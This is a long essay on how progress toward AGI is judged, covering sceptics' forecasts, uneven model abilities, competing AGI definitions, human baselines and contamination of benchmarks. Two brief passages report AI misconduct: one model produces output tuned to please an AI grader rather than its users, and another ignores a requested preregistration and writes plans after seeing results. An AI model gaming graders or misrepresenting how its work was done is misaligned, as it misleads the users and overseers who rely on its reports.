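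The reaction to GPT-6.2 Astra in November fits the sceptics' view better. Zvi found the model very good at producing output that an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wants. This is what one would expect from Sutskever's account of how companies choose their training tasks. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". But admirers who had hard mathematical problems did benefit from Astra.

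Users' experience is an indirect measure of a model's ability. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Arvind Narayanan of Princeton describes his team's work on the factors besides capability that determine whether an AI system is useful in practice. If one of those factors is limiting users, a more capable model won't help them much, and their disappointment will look the same as if models had stopped improving.

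### Could any result count against the sceptics?

In 2022, Scott Alexander made the best-known complaint about this kind of scepticism. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which a company releases an impressive model, and someone, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it fails and says that these require true intelligence. A bigger model then does those tasks, and the critics find slightly harder ones. Alexander's evidence was Marcus's own lists of flaws in OpenAI's early GPT models, most of which later versions soon fixed. Marcus replied that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*).

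His response to Astra invites the same complaint. In *GPT 5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming*, Marcus counted a weak score on ARC-AGI-2 against GPT-5. A year later, he counted Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 in favour of his own position because of how it had succeeded. These judgments can be consistent. If symbolic world models are necessary, a system that mastered unfamiliar games without one would refute him, and Astra did not do that. But a set of written notes can pass as a symbolic world model, so it is hard to imagine a success he could not explain the same way.

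Pinker's point that researchers need better tests as they learn more applies here too. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023) argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. Nobody could find out how a self-driving car copes with emergency crews or wet concrete until it could stay in its lane. Believers in scale also claim that new abilities emerge as error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin accept that the power law can be refuted, but say this stronger claim cannot, because nobody who makes it says which abilities will appear or when.

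The sceptics' reply is that they do name failures in advance. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, Marcus has put forward these:

- In 2022, in *Game over for the latest paradigm*, he suggested that some important tasks might not improve with scale. His most vivid example was working out what a speaker implies without saying it.
- At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks. In September 2026 he wrote that no AI had yet succeeded at any of them, as far as he knew.
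- In August 2025 he said that a system would have impressed him if it had gone a week without users finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors".
- In September 2026 he suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and would do best in fields where someone can verify the answer.

Some of these tests are better than others. The result of the week-without-errors test depends heavily on how many people are looking for errors. A model that gave a billion answers a day would still make a thousand ridiculous mistakes daily if it made one in every million answers. The forecast about open-ended tasks has no threshold, although GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble working out what users want is the kind of problem Marcus had in mind. The bet with Brundage is the best test because it fixes the tasks beforehand and gives someone with the opposite view a reason to check the result.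 Freddie deBoer, another sceptic, has proposed a similar three-year bet in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*.

Some sceptics also argue that passing certain benchmarks never showed much. François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people, and said in 2024 that even children could do them. On this view, solving the puzzles shows that a model has some ability to adapt to something new, but reveals little about how close that ability is to a person's.

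The argument is sound, but people cited near-zero scores on these puzzles as proof that language models lacked basic intelligence. Anyone who did so has to accept a pass as some evidence of intelligence, even if it counts for less than the failures did. Astra also did more than pass, since ARC Prize found it more efficient than people on nearly every level. The result still leaves open whether a model that plays these games so well can do as well on a problem that has no rules to discover and no final score.

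## The case that ability is too uneven for a single human level

Some people doubt that ability is a single quantity, though believers in steady progress and sceptics both tend to treat it as one that is either still rising toward the human level or flattening out below it. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and can do nothing else, whereas the first language models could attempt almost any topic but were barely articulate. Musser uses this contrast in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* to show that how general a system is differs from how good it is. He quotes Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, as saying that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

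Researchers call today's models jagged because they can fail at tasks that look no harder than others they excel at. Whether such a model has reached human level depends on which tasks one counts and how much weight each gets.

### Where two strong models fell short

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had access to Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch and described his tests in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs. Even by this narrow definition, he judged Fable to be only "almost" AGI, or what he calls Jagged AGI.

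Mollick gave Fable deliberately varied work. From a single prompt, Fable turned a small USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first try. Mollick then told it to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan, though Fable put the chance of success at only 20% to 40%. He stopped the test before Fable contacted any customers, so nobody knows whether it could have run the business.

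For the research task, Fable had to find an unsolved question about entrepreneurship, find data and write a paper. It estimated that company registrations rose by about 17% in Colorado when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% in the UK when the fee went from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. It had taken less than an hour of his time.

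But it was 182 pages long. Other AI agents had criticised each draft, and Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study, meaning to put the hypothesis and methods on public record before seeing the results. Fable instead kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results.

A similar thing happened when Mollick asked Fable for a fun, engaging version of a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable first built a fifteen-week course website with tests, which was accurate but joyless. When Mollick told it to make something beautiful, it built a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of the poems that did not take into account what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick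 had pointed it out, but it had identified none of them on its own.

Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions, and a human web designer with the same brief might also have produced a dull first draft. Preregistration is a clearer case, because he had asked for it and whether it happened is hardly a matter of taste. These are still one person's impressions, and he says no human has fully checked the paper's results.

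Zvi Mowshowitz found a sharper version of the same split in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he describes as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He reports that it misreads what users want, a problem he had thought AI was past. Testers at Every found that it gave up too early when asked to build software from start to finish. Some users work around this by having another company's model assign Astra the hard science or mathematics and keep it on task.

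People disagree about Astra's weak spots. One programmer thought it wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models but had worse judgment, while Every disliked its writing. Benchmarks don't help much to settle the disagreement. Astra has the top score on TasteVal, a test of "research taste", but Mowshowitz suspects the test mostly measures skill at designing experiments.

*Infinite midwit*, an essay from Experimental History, offers a reason why tests miss this kind of weakness. It separates problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, which take "objective intelligence", from vague ones such as how to live a good life, which take "subjective intelligence". Developers can train and score the objective kind, and according to the essay, language models have only that kind. This last claim goes too far, since Mollick saw creativity and judgment in a short film that Fable made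 from one loose prompt. But the essay does explain why a model could top every leaderboard and still produce 182 pages.

### What the definitions count

Mollick based his verdict on a definition he chose for one post. The best-known definitions differ in which tasks they include, which people they use for comparison and how they treat a weak spot.

OpenAI's charter sets a standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this standard into two conditions, ability across different kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing every step. Because the standard covers only "most" valuable work, a system could fail badly at a large minority of it and still pass. The charter doesn't specify how to weigh one kind of work against another. If the weights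 are based on what people currently pay for each kind, they will change as AI spreads, because work that machines do cheaply tends to fall in price.

**Levels of AGI.** Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, object that the charter may miss abilities with no well-defined economic value, such as artistic creativity. Their own scheme, from Google DeepMind, rates a system on depth (how well it does a task compared with people) and breadth (the range of tasks it does that well). Above the lowest level, they compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, such as fluent, literate adults for English writing. "Emerging" AGI matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*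 (2025), there are two further levels, one requiring the 99th percentile and the other requiring performance above all humans.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. Under this scheme, a system can be superhuman at some tasks without its overall rating rising. Morris and colleagues also treat some abilities as prerequisites, including learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification. Astra's trouble working out what users want comes close to a failure to know when to ask. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think the scheme is too crude because it calls every system either narrow or general. They propose five grades of generality instead.

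**Chollet and ARC Prize.** François Chollet judges a system more by how it learns new skills than by the skills it already has. By this standard, AGI could learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. His reason, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, is that existing benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning, and a model trained on vast amounts of text acquires knowledge comparatively easily. The word "any" makes this the strictest of the definitions, because a system fails it if there is even one skill that people can learn and the system can't. It also makes the definition hard to test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar games, but Live Science reports that ARC Prize doesn't consider even a near-perfect score proof of AGI, because closed, rule-bound puzzles don't capture the complexity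 of the real world.

**Ten cognitive domains.** In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song, Gary Marcus and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI on ten domains adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. Each domain is worth ten points, so a score of 100 signifies AGI.

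| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts and common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it learns from experience | 0 | 0 |
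| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise for 2026 models. In August, the definition's website, also by Hendrycks and colleagues, still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

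A model's total score depends heavily on which abilities are counted. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell, touch and movement, from a standard list of sixteen. Adding six domains of equal weight, with a score of zero in each, would cut GPT-5's total from 57% to about 36%. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensorimotor ability half of the score for generality, so a program with no body could score at most 50%.

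Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the more general criticism that psychological theory determines the domains, but whoever applies it chooses the weights and the rule for combining the scores.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes scoring a system separately on ten faculties rather than giving it a single total. The faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. An evaluator would give the system private tests of each faculty, and give the same tests under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The resulting profile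 would show, for each faculty, the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The three published profiles describe imaginary systems, because too few good tests exist for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. When DeepMind released the framework in March, it announced a public competition to build the missing tests (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

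Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools. By that standard, a product that paired Astra with a second model to keep it on task would be judged on what the two do together. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such help. They use the term "capability contortion" for using a strength to cover for a weakness, as when a developer feeds a model a huge amount of text with every request because it can't retain anything between requests. They argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. People rely on notebooks and colleagues too, so whether a system uses a workaround matters less than whether the workaround still works on the longest tasks the system has to do.

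### One profile, four results

Even people who agree on the domains and the weights have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a model scores 100% in eight domains and 10% in the other two.

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten: (8 × 100 + 2 × 10)/10 = 82%.
- The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root: (1⁸ × 0.1²)^(1/10) ≈ 0.63, or 63%.
- The minimum is the weakest score, 10%.
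- A "most tasks" rule looks at the level the model reaches in more than half of the domains, which is 100%.

The same model can be fully at human level, about four-fifths of the way there, less than two-thirds, or a tenth, depending on how its scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) explains the difference by how far each rule lets a strength make up for a weakness. An arithmetic mean allows this point for point, a geometric mean only partly, and a minimum not at all. Fourati averages the results over a range of rules, from the arithmetic mean to one stricter than the geometric mean.

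If 100% in a domain counts as meeting the human standard there, the definitions treat this model as follows:

| Definition | Rule it implies | Verdict on the example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most work, weighted by economic value | AGI, if the eight strong domains carry most of the value |
| Morris and colleagues | Level reached on most tasks, with prerequisites | AGI, unless a weak domain is a prerequisite such as learning |
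| Hendrycks and colleagues | Arithmetic mean, with AGI at 100% | 82%, so not AGI |
| Fourati | Range of means, including the geometric | 63% on the geometric mean, so not AGI |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Minimum over all skills | Not AGI |
| Burnell and colleagues | No total, only a profile | Significant weaknesses in two faculties |

Hendrycks and colleagues set a stricter standard than their use of an average suggests. No domain can score above 100%, so a model can average 100% only with full marks in all ten. The average shows how far a model has come, but reaching 100% is as hard as it would be if they counted only the lowest domain score. They also warn that the average can mislead below 100%, because a model that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still have a form of amnesia.

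No rule is right for every purpose. Only the model's strongest abilities matter to someone who wants a proof that a computer can check, since poor taste would do no harm. But when a task needs several abilities, the weakest one can limit the result. Mollick's paper needed a good question, sound statistics and an author willing to cut, and more statistics did not make up for the missing cuts. A gap that looks small on a list of abilities may therefore affect a large share of real assignments.

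The rule for combining scores also affects whether AI seems to be levelling off. In the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the arithmetic mean more than doubled, but the minimum stayed at zero because neither model could store new long-term memories. Scores for retrieval and speed didn't change either.

Another problem with the geometric mean is that a single zero score makes it zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth, and gets 16% for GPT-5. With a floor of 1% instead, the scores in the table would give about 39%. He also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% on memory storage. That change would raise the arithmetic mean by just three points but the geometric mean from 16% to about 54%, so how large the improvement looks depends on which mean is used.

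### People are uneven too

Many brilliant mathematicians sing badly or forget everyday things, and nobody concludes that they fall short of human level. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, says that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and that different abilities can even be in tension with each other. If people's abilities are uneven, it seems unfair to count unevenness against a machine.

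The objection works well against definitions that allow no weak spots. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half of their sample, but few people would meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. They are related, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in eleven would be.

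Fourati replies that human unevenness has limits. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and extreme imbalance usually goes with impairment. Musser notes that some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, but that imbalance results from an injury. GPT-5, in its normal condition, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories.

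These correlations are also why exams work for people. An employer who hires someone with a good degree is relying on many things the university never tested, and is usually right to. Anyone who could have designed Fable's study of filing fees would probably have known that readers don't want 182 pages. A language model's tested abilities are a much less reliable guide to its untested ones, so the same score is weaker evidence.

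The reply is weaker on taste and judgment. Psychologists found the correlations by giving people tests, and if the argument in *Infinite midwit* is right, those tests all measured the objective kind of intelligence. It is then an open question whether people who score well also tend to have good taste, and most readers will know someone with one but not the other. The reply also doesn't show that there is a single human level for a machine to reach, since there isn't one if people differ this much from one ability to the next.

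How long models will stay this uneven depends on the cause. Mineault (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, thinks that some brain functions shape what people do but leave little trace in text and other records of behaviour, so models trained on those records learn them poorly. He proposes collecting data on how people think as well as on what they produce. If he is right, the gaps should persist through several more generations of models trained in the present way. Mollick expects the gaps to close sooner. He finds this phase of Jagged AGI exciting but wonders "a bit anxiously, how long it will last" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*). Mineault's explanation would be in serious doubt if the next Fable, with no new kind of training data, cut its paper to thirty pages without being told.

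## Which humans the models are compared with

The human score on a test depends on which people researchers choose, what they tell them, how much time they give them, what they pay them, and how they calculate a score from the answers. These choices can matter more than the differences between models. On MMLU, the estimated score for experts is 55 percentage points higher than the score crowdworkers got.

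### How researchers make a human baseline

In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired workers through an online platform to take the GLUE language tests. For each of the nine tasks, workers read brief instructions and answered 20 practice questions, and only those who got at least 65% right could continue. The practice paid $7.60 an hour on average and the real test about $17. Five workers then answered each of up to 500 test questions, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. The resulting human average was 87.1, which a model passed in the summer of 2019.

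The "human" score in this comparison was therefore the majority vote of five lightly trained people. Voting raises the score. If each of five people is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Real workers often make the same mistakes, so voting helps them less. Light training lowers the score, which is why Nangia and Bowman called their figure a conservative estimate.

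The amount of training can affect whether a model beats the workers. In one task, which is to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT, a Google language model, beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures used. But it had learned from 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, it scored below the workers. On another task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, linguistics PhD students in an earlier study had scored 71.3, compared with 66.4 for the workers.

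Some of the workers' apparent mistakes came from unclear instructions. On questions where all five workers agreed, the workers' average score rose from 87.1 to 93.7, while BERT's rose only from 80.5 to 83.5. Nangia and Bowman suspected that on some tasks the workers could not tell from short instructions where the test's creators had drawn the line between labels. A model can learn where that line is from thousands of examples.

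### Crowdworkers, specialists and outsiders

MMLU has two human figures, 34.5% for crowdworkers who took the test and 89.8% for experts, which is an estimate because no group of experts took it. Hendrycks and colleagues started their expert estimate from the 95th-percentile score on the real exams, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind paper on the model Gopher, explains that the expert figure is an average of separate estimates for each subject.

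The 89.8% is therefore the score of an imaginary team of 57 specialists, each answering only the questions in their own subject. A doctor who did very well on the medical questions would probably do much worse on formal logic or international law. A model that scored 80% in every subject would probably beat any living person on the whole test but still be below "expert level".

GPQA's scores of 65% for experts and 34% for skilled outsiders come from people who actually answered the questions. The outsiders could search the web and spent over 30 minutes on each question on average, so haste or a lack of reference material can't easily explain the gap between the groups. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* also gives an expert score of 74%, corrected for problems that the experts identified in retrospect. A model that scored 70% would beat the experts' original score but not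 their corrected one.

However, developers mostly report scores on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, while the human scores of 65% and 34% come from the full set. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* still lists those two figures beside the subset. The test's builders kept a question in Diamond only if both of the experts who checked it had answered correctly and most of the outsiders had not, so those experts scored 100% on Diamond by construction. A new group of experts would score less, because some of the original correct answers were lucky guesses, but they would probably beat 65%, because the selection removed the questions that experts had got wrong. A model that scores 93% on Diamond may well be ahead of such a group, but the usual comparison with 65% exaggerates its lead.

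Other fields of AI have set a much higher standard. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) point out that IBM's Deep Blue had to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and that its Watson system had to beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. If chess researchers had compared their systems with casual players, they could have announced superhuman chess years before 1997. Declerck and colleagues argue that researchers in language processing often estimate a vague human baseline and treat it as an established level that a system simply has to beat.

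### Half a point on SuperGLUE

By March 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model led SuperGLUE with a score of 90.3, above the human average of 89.8. That human average came mostly from crowdworkers, though it happens to equal MMLU's estimate for experts. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that the model's average was above that of a human baseline, but AI had not surpassed people on every task.

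Wang and colleagues measured human performance themselves on only some of the tasks and took the other figures from earlier papers, so the methods and participants' pay varied between tasks. The table shows six of the tasks, with the best score among the five leading models in 2023.

| Task | How researchers got the human score | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | Majority of five, $23.75 an hour | 89.0 | 92.4 |
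| COPA (cause and effect) | Majority of five, $23.75 an hour | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | Majority of five, $17 an hour | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| MultiRC (reading several sentences) | Majority of four, pay not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD (filling a gap in a news story) | Crowdworkers, $3.60 an hour | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| WiC (same sense of a word?) | Average of individuals | 80.0 | 77.7 |

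Two of the models' biggest leads were on MultiRC and ReCoRD, where the pay of the people tested was unknown or very low. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay explains part of those leads. SuperGLUE gives eight tasks equal weight, so DeBERTa's half-point lead on the average equals four points on a single task. If better-motivated people had scored four points more on MultiRC and the same on everything else, they would have tied with DeBERTa.

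The human scores are also less precise than they look. On BoolQ, people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of those the models answered. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a standard error of about three points, so the best model's lead there could easily be due to which questions people happened to get.

Practice is another difference. The leading systems had trained on examples of each task, and in early 2023 these specialised systems were roughly level with people on COPA, a test with two options per question on which people scored 100. ChatGPT, the most famous general-purpose model at the time, was not specially trained for the tasks and scored 58.0, only slightly above the 50 expected from guessing.

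Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman. They added that the opposite claim was also unsupported, because no one had run a fair comparison.

Headlines have been less cautious. In 2024, *Nature* announced that AI "now beats humans at basic tasks", on the strength of that year's AI Index. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell replied in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from beating them at that ability. A test called "reading comprehension" covers whatever its questions happen to cover. She gives four reasons why the two can come apart:

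- The model may have seen the questions in training.
- It may have seen similar questions and be reusing their patterns.
- It may rely on a shortcut. One system for recognising skin cancer used the presence of a ruler in the photograph as a clue.
- Its score may not predict performance in the real world the way a person's does.

Her objection would still apply if researchers had recruited, paid and trained people perfectly. Better human baselines would show more accurately whether models or people score higher on the test, but would leave open how much the difference matters outside it.

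### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the answers marked as correct in these tests are wrong. Declerck and colleagues found a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion whose answer key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader would give both the same label, so one would be scored as wrong.

Errors in the answer key lower the highest score that knowledge alone can earn. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the key is wrong on 100 of them, a hypothetical rate chosen for easy arithmetic. Someone who knows every answer would score 90%.

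An expert who knows 95% of the answers gets 855 marks on the 900 sound questions. On the other 100, she gets a mark only when her wrong answer is the one in the key, which adds about two marks, for 857 in total. A beginner who knows 40% of the answers gets 360 marks on the sound questions and about 20 on the faulty ones. The errors in the key lower the expert's score by more than nine percentage points and the beginner's by only two, so the gap between their scores is smaller than the gap in what they know.

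A model may also learn the answer key's systematic errors from training examples labelled in the same way. Suppose it answers 90% of the sound questions correctly and reproduces half of the key's errors. It gets 810 marks on the sound questions and 50 on those with wrong keys. Its total of 860 is slightly higher than that of an expert who answers more of the sound questions correctly.

The comparison can also understate how well models do against humans. MMLU's expert figure is based partly on real exam results, which mistakes in MMLU's answer key do not lower. If a tenth of that key were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90% and appear to have only just caught up with the experts.

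### Timing people instead of marking them

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It then works out a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which the model's success rate drops to 50%.

METR chose the people it compared with models more carefully than most evaluators do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that they were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional networks and made them pass a qualifying task. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, with the same instructions. They could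 search the web but could not use AI assistants on most tasks.

Barring human test-takers from using AI allows a direct comparison between person and machine, but a professional in 2026 might well use an AI assistant. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) want researchers to test people and AI working together as well as AI alone. They cite a study in which such teams judged the quality of published evidence more accurately than people or AI alone.

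Even with well-chosen people, METR's results depend heavily on how it treats their failures. It calculates the length of a task from successful attempts only, and on many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of people's attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for these professionals, using the same method as for the models. It was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, which might suggest a horizon of about eight hours. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, which is longer than the professionals' calculated horizon but less than a quarter of eight hours.

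Kwa and colleagues think the hour-and-a-half figure is artificially low. The contractors' bonuses rewarded speed, and a contractor could often earn more by guessing or giving up early and starting another task. That is a good reason to distrust the lower figure, but it doesn't show that eight hours is right.

How well a person knows the project makes an even larger difference. METR gave outside contractors a few real problems from its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore advises readers to read a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. If the ratios from those few problems held generally, the same task would take someone who knew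 the code between 7 and 24 minutes.

The longest tasks have the fewest measurements of how long people take. In January, METR (2026) reported that its enlarged set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of them, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. The longest tasks matter most for judging the strongest models, because those models can already do most of the shorter ones.

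The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the reason may be that people spend much of their time on a short task getting started. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, Kwa and colleagues found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

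### What developers should report

Readers often can't allow for all this because they don't know how the researchers tested people. Akhtar and colleagues left human baselines out of their definition of saturation because these are "often unavailable or inconsistently measured". They cite a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*.

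*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends that a developer disclose how many people took the test, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from three leading developers against the whole standard, of which human baselines are one part. All three gave several of the recommended details but were inconsistent about many others, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

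Declerck and colleagues would go further and publish every person's individual answers. This may be the most useful of the proposals, because readers could then choose whether to compare a model with the average person, the best person or the majority vote.

### What a poor baseline can still show

Defenders of human comparisons can argue that even flawed human baselines show progress if they stay fixed, as the two human scores on MMLU have. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, about 17% of the way from the crowdworkers' score to the estimated expert score. Gopher scored 60% in December 2021, 46% of the way. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported 67.6% for DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, 60% of the way. By the start of 2025, leading models scored above 90%, higher than the estimated expert score.

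If the expert estimate were off by five points in either direction, GPT-3 would have been between 16% and 19% of the way there, and Chinchilla between 55% and 66%. In either case, the models covered a large part of the distance in two years. Progress was also faster than forecasters expected, a comparison that doesn't depend on a human baseline. They had predicted a score of about 63% by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that more than a year early.

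The same five points matter a great deal once a model's score is close to the experts'. A model that scores 90% is about five points ahead of the experts if their true score is 84.8%, and about five points behind if it is 94.8%. Imperfect baselines are therefore good evidence that models have improved a lot on a test, but poor evidence of when they matched human performance, which is what most headlines are about.

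*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that comparing models with people's actual success rates gives a better picture of progress toward human level than METR's usual measure, even though METR's data on human failures is flawed. The usual measure holds models to the same success rate however long the task, whereas people succeed less often as tasks get longer. Using human success rates, the post estimates that models will match people in roughly 2026 or 2027, with a lot of uncertainty.

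It is reasonable for a human baseline to count people's failures at long tasks, since a standard that most professionals could not meet hardly represents human performance. But METR's contractors had a financial reason to give up early, while models have no such incentive and do not get bored. The contractors' failure rates therefore probably understate people's ability, and a model could pass this baseline well before it could match a professional paid to finish the job.

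## Whether a higher score comes from ability or from exposure to the test

Even a perfect human baseline would not show why a model's score rose. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models change real software, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The models may have become much better at programming, but they may also have seen the solutions in training, practised on very similar tasks, or passed because the test was faulty.

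### Questions that leak into the training data

Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat, because people copy and discuss popular benchmarks all over the internet. Akhtar and colleagues cite an analysis which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples in training. Developers often delete training text that shares long strings of words with a benchmark, but this can miss reworded copies of the questions.

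Outsiders can rarely see the training data, so they look for signs of memorisation. They can blank out part of a question and see whether the model restores the exact wording, or measure the probability the model assigns to the question's text. They can also write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that has learned the subject should do about as well on these as on the old ones.

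Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems from 2021 on which the best models scored over 95%. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without AI help. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 22% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was probably no harder.

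The worst-affected models did 8% worse on the new problems than on the old ones. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the wording of the old questions also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. But the leading models, including the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, showed little or no drop.

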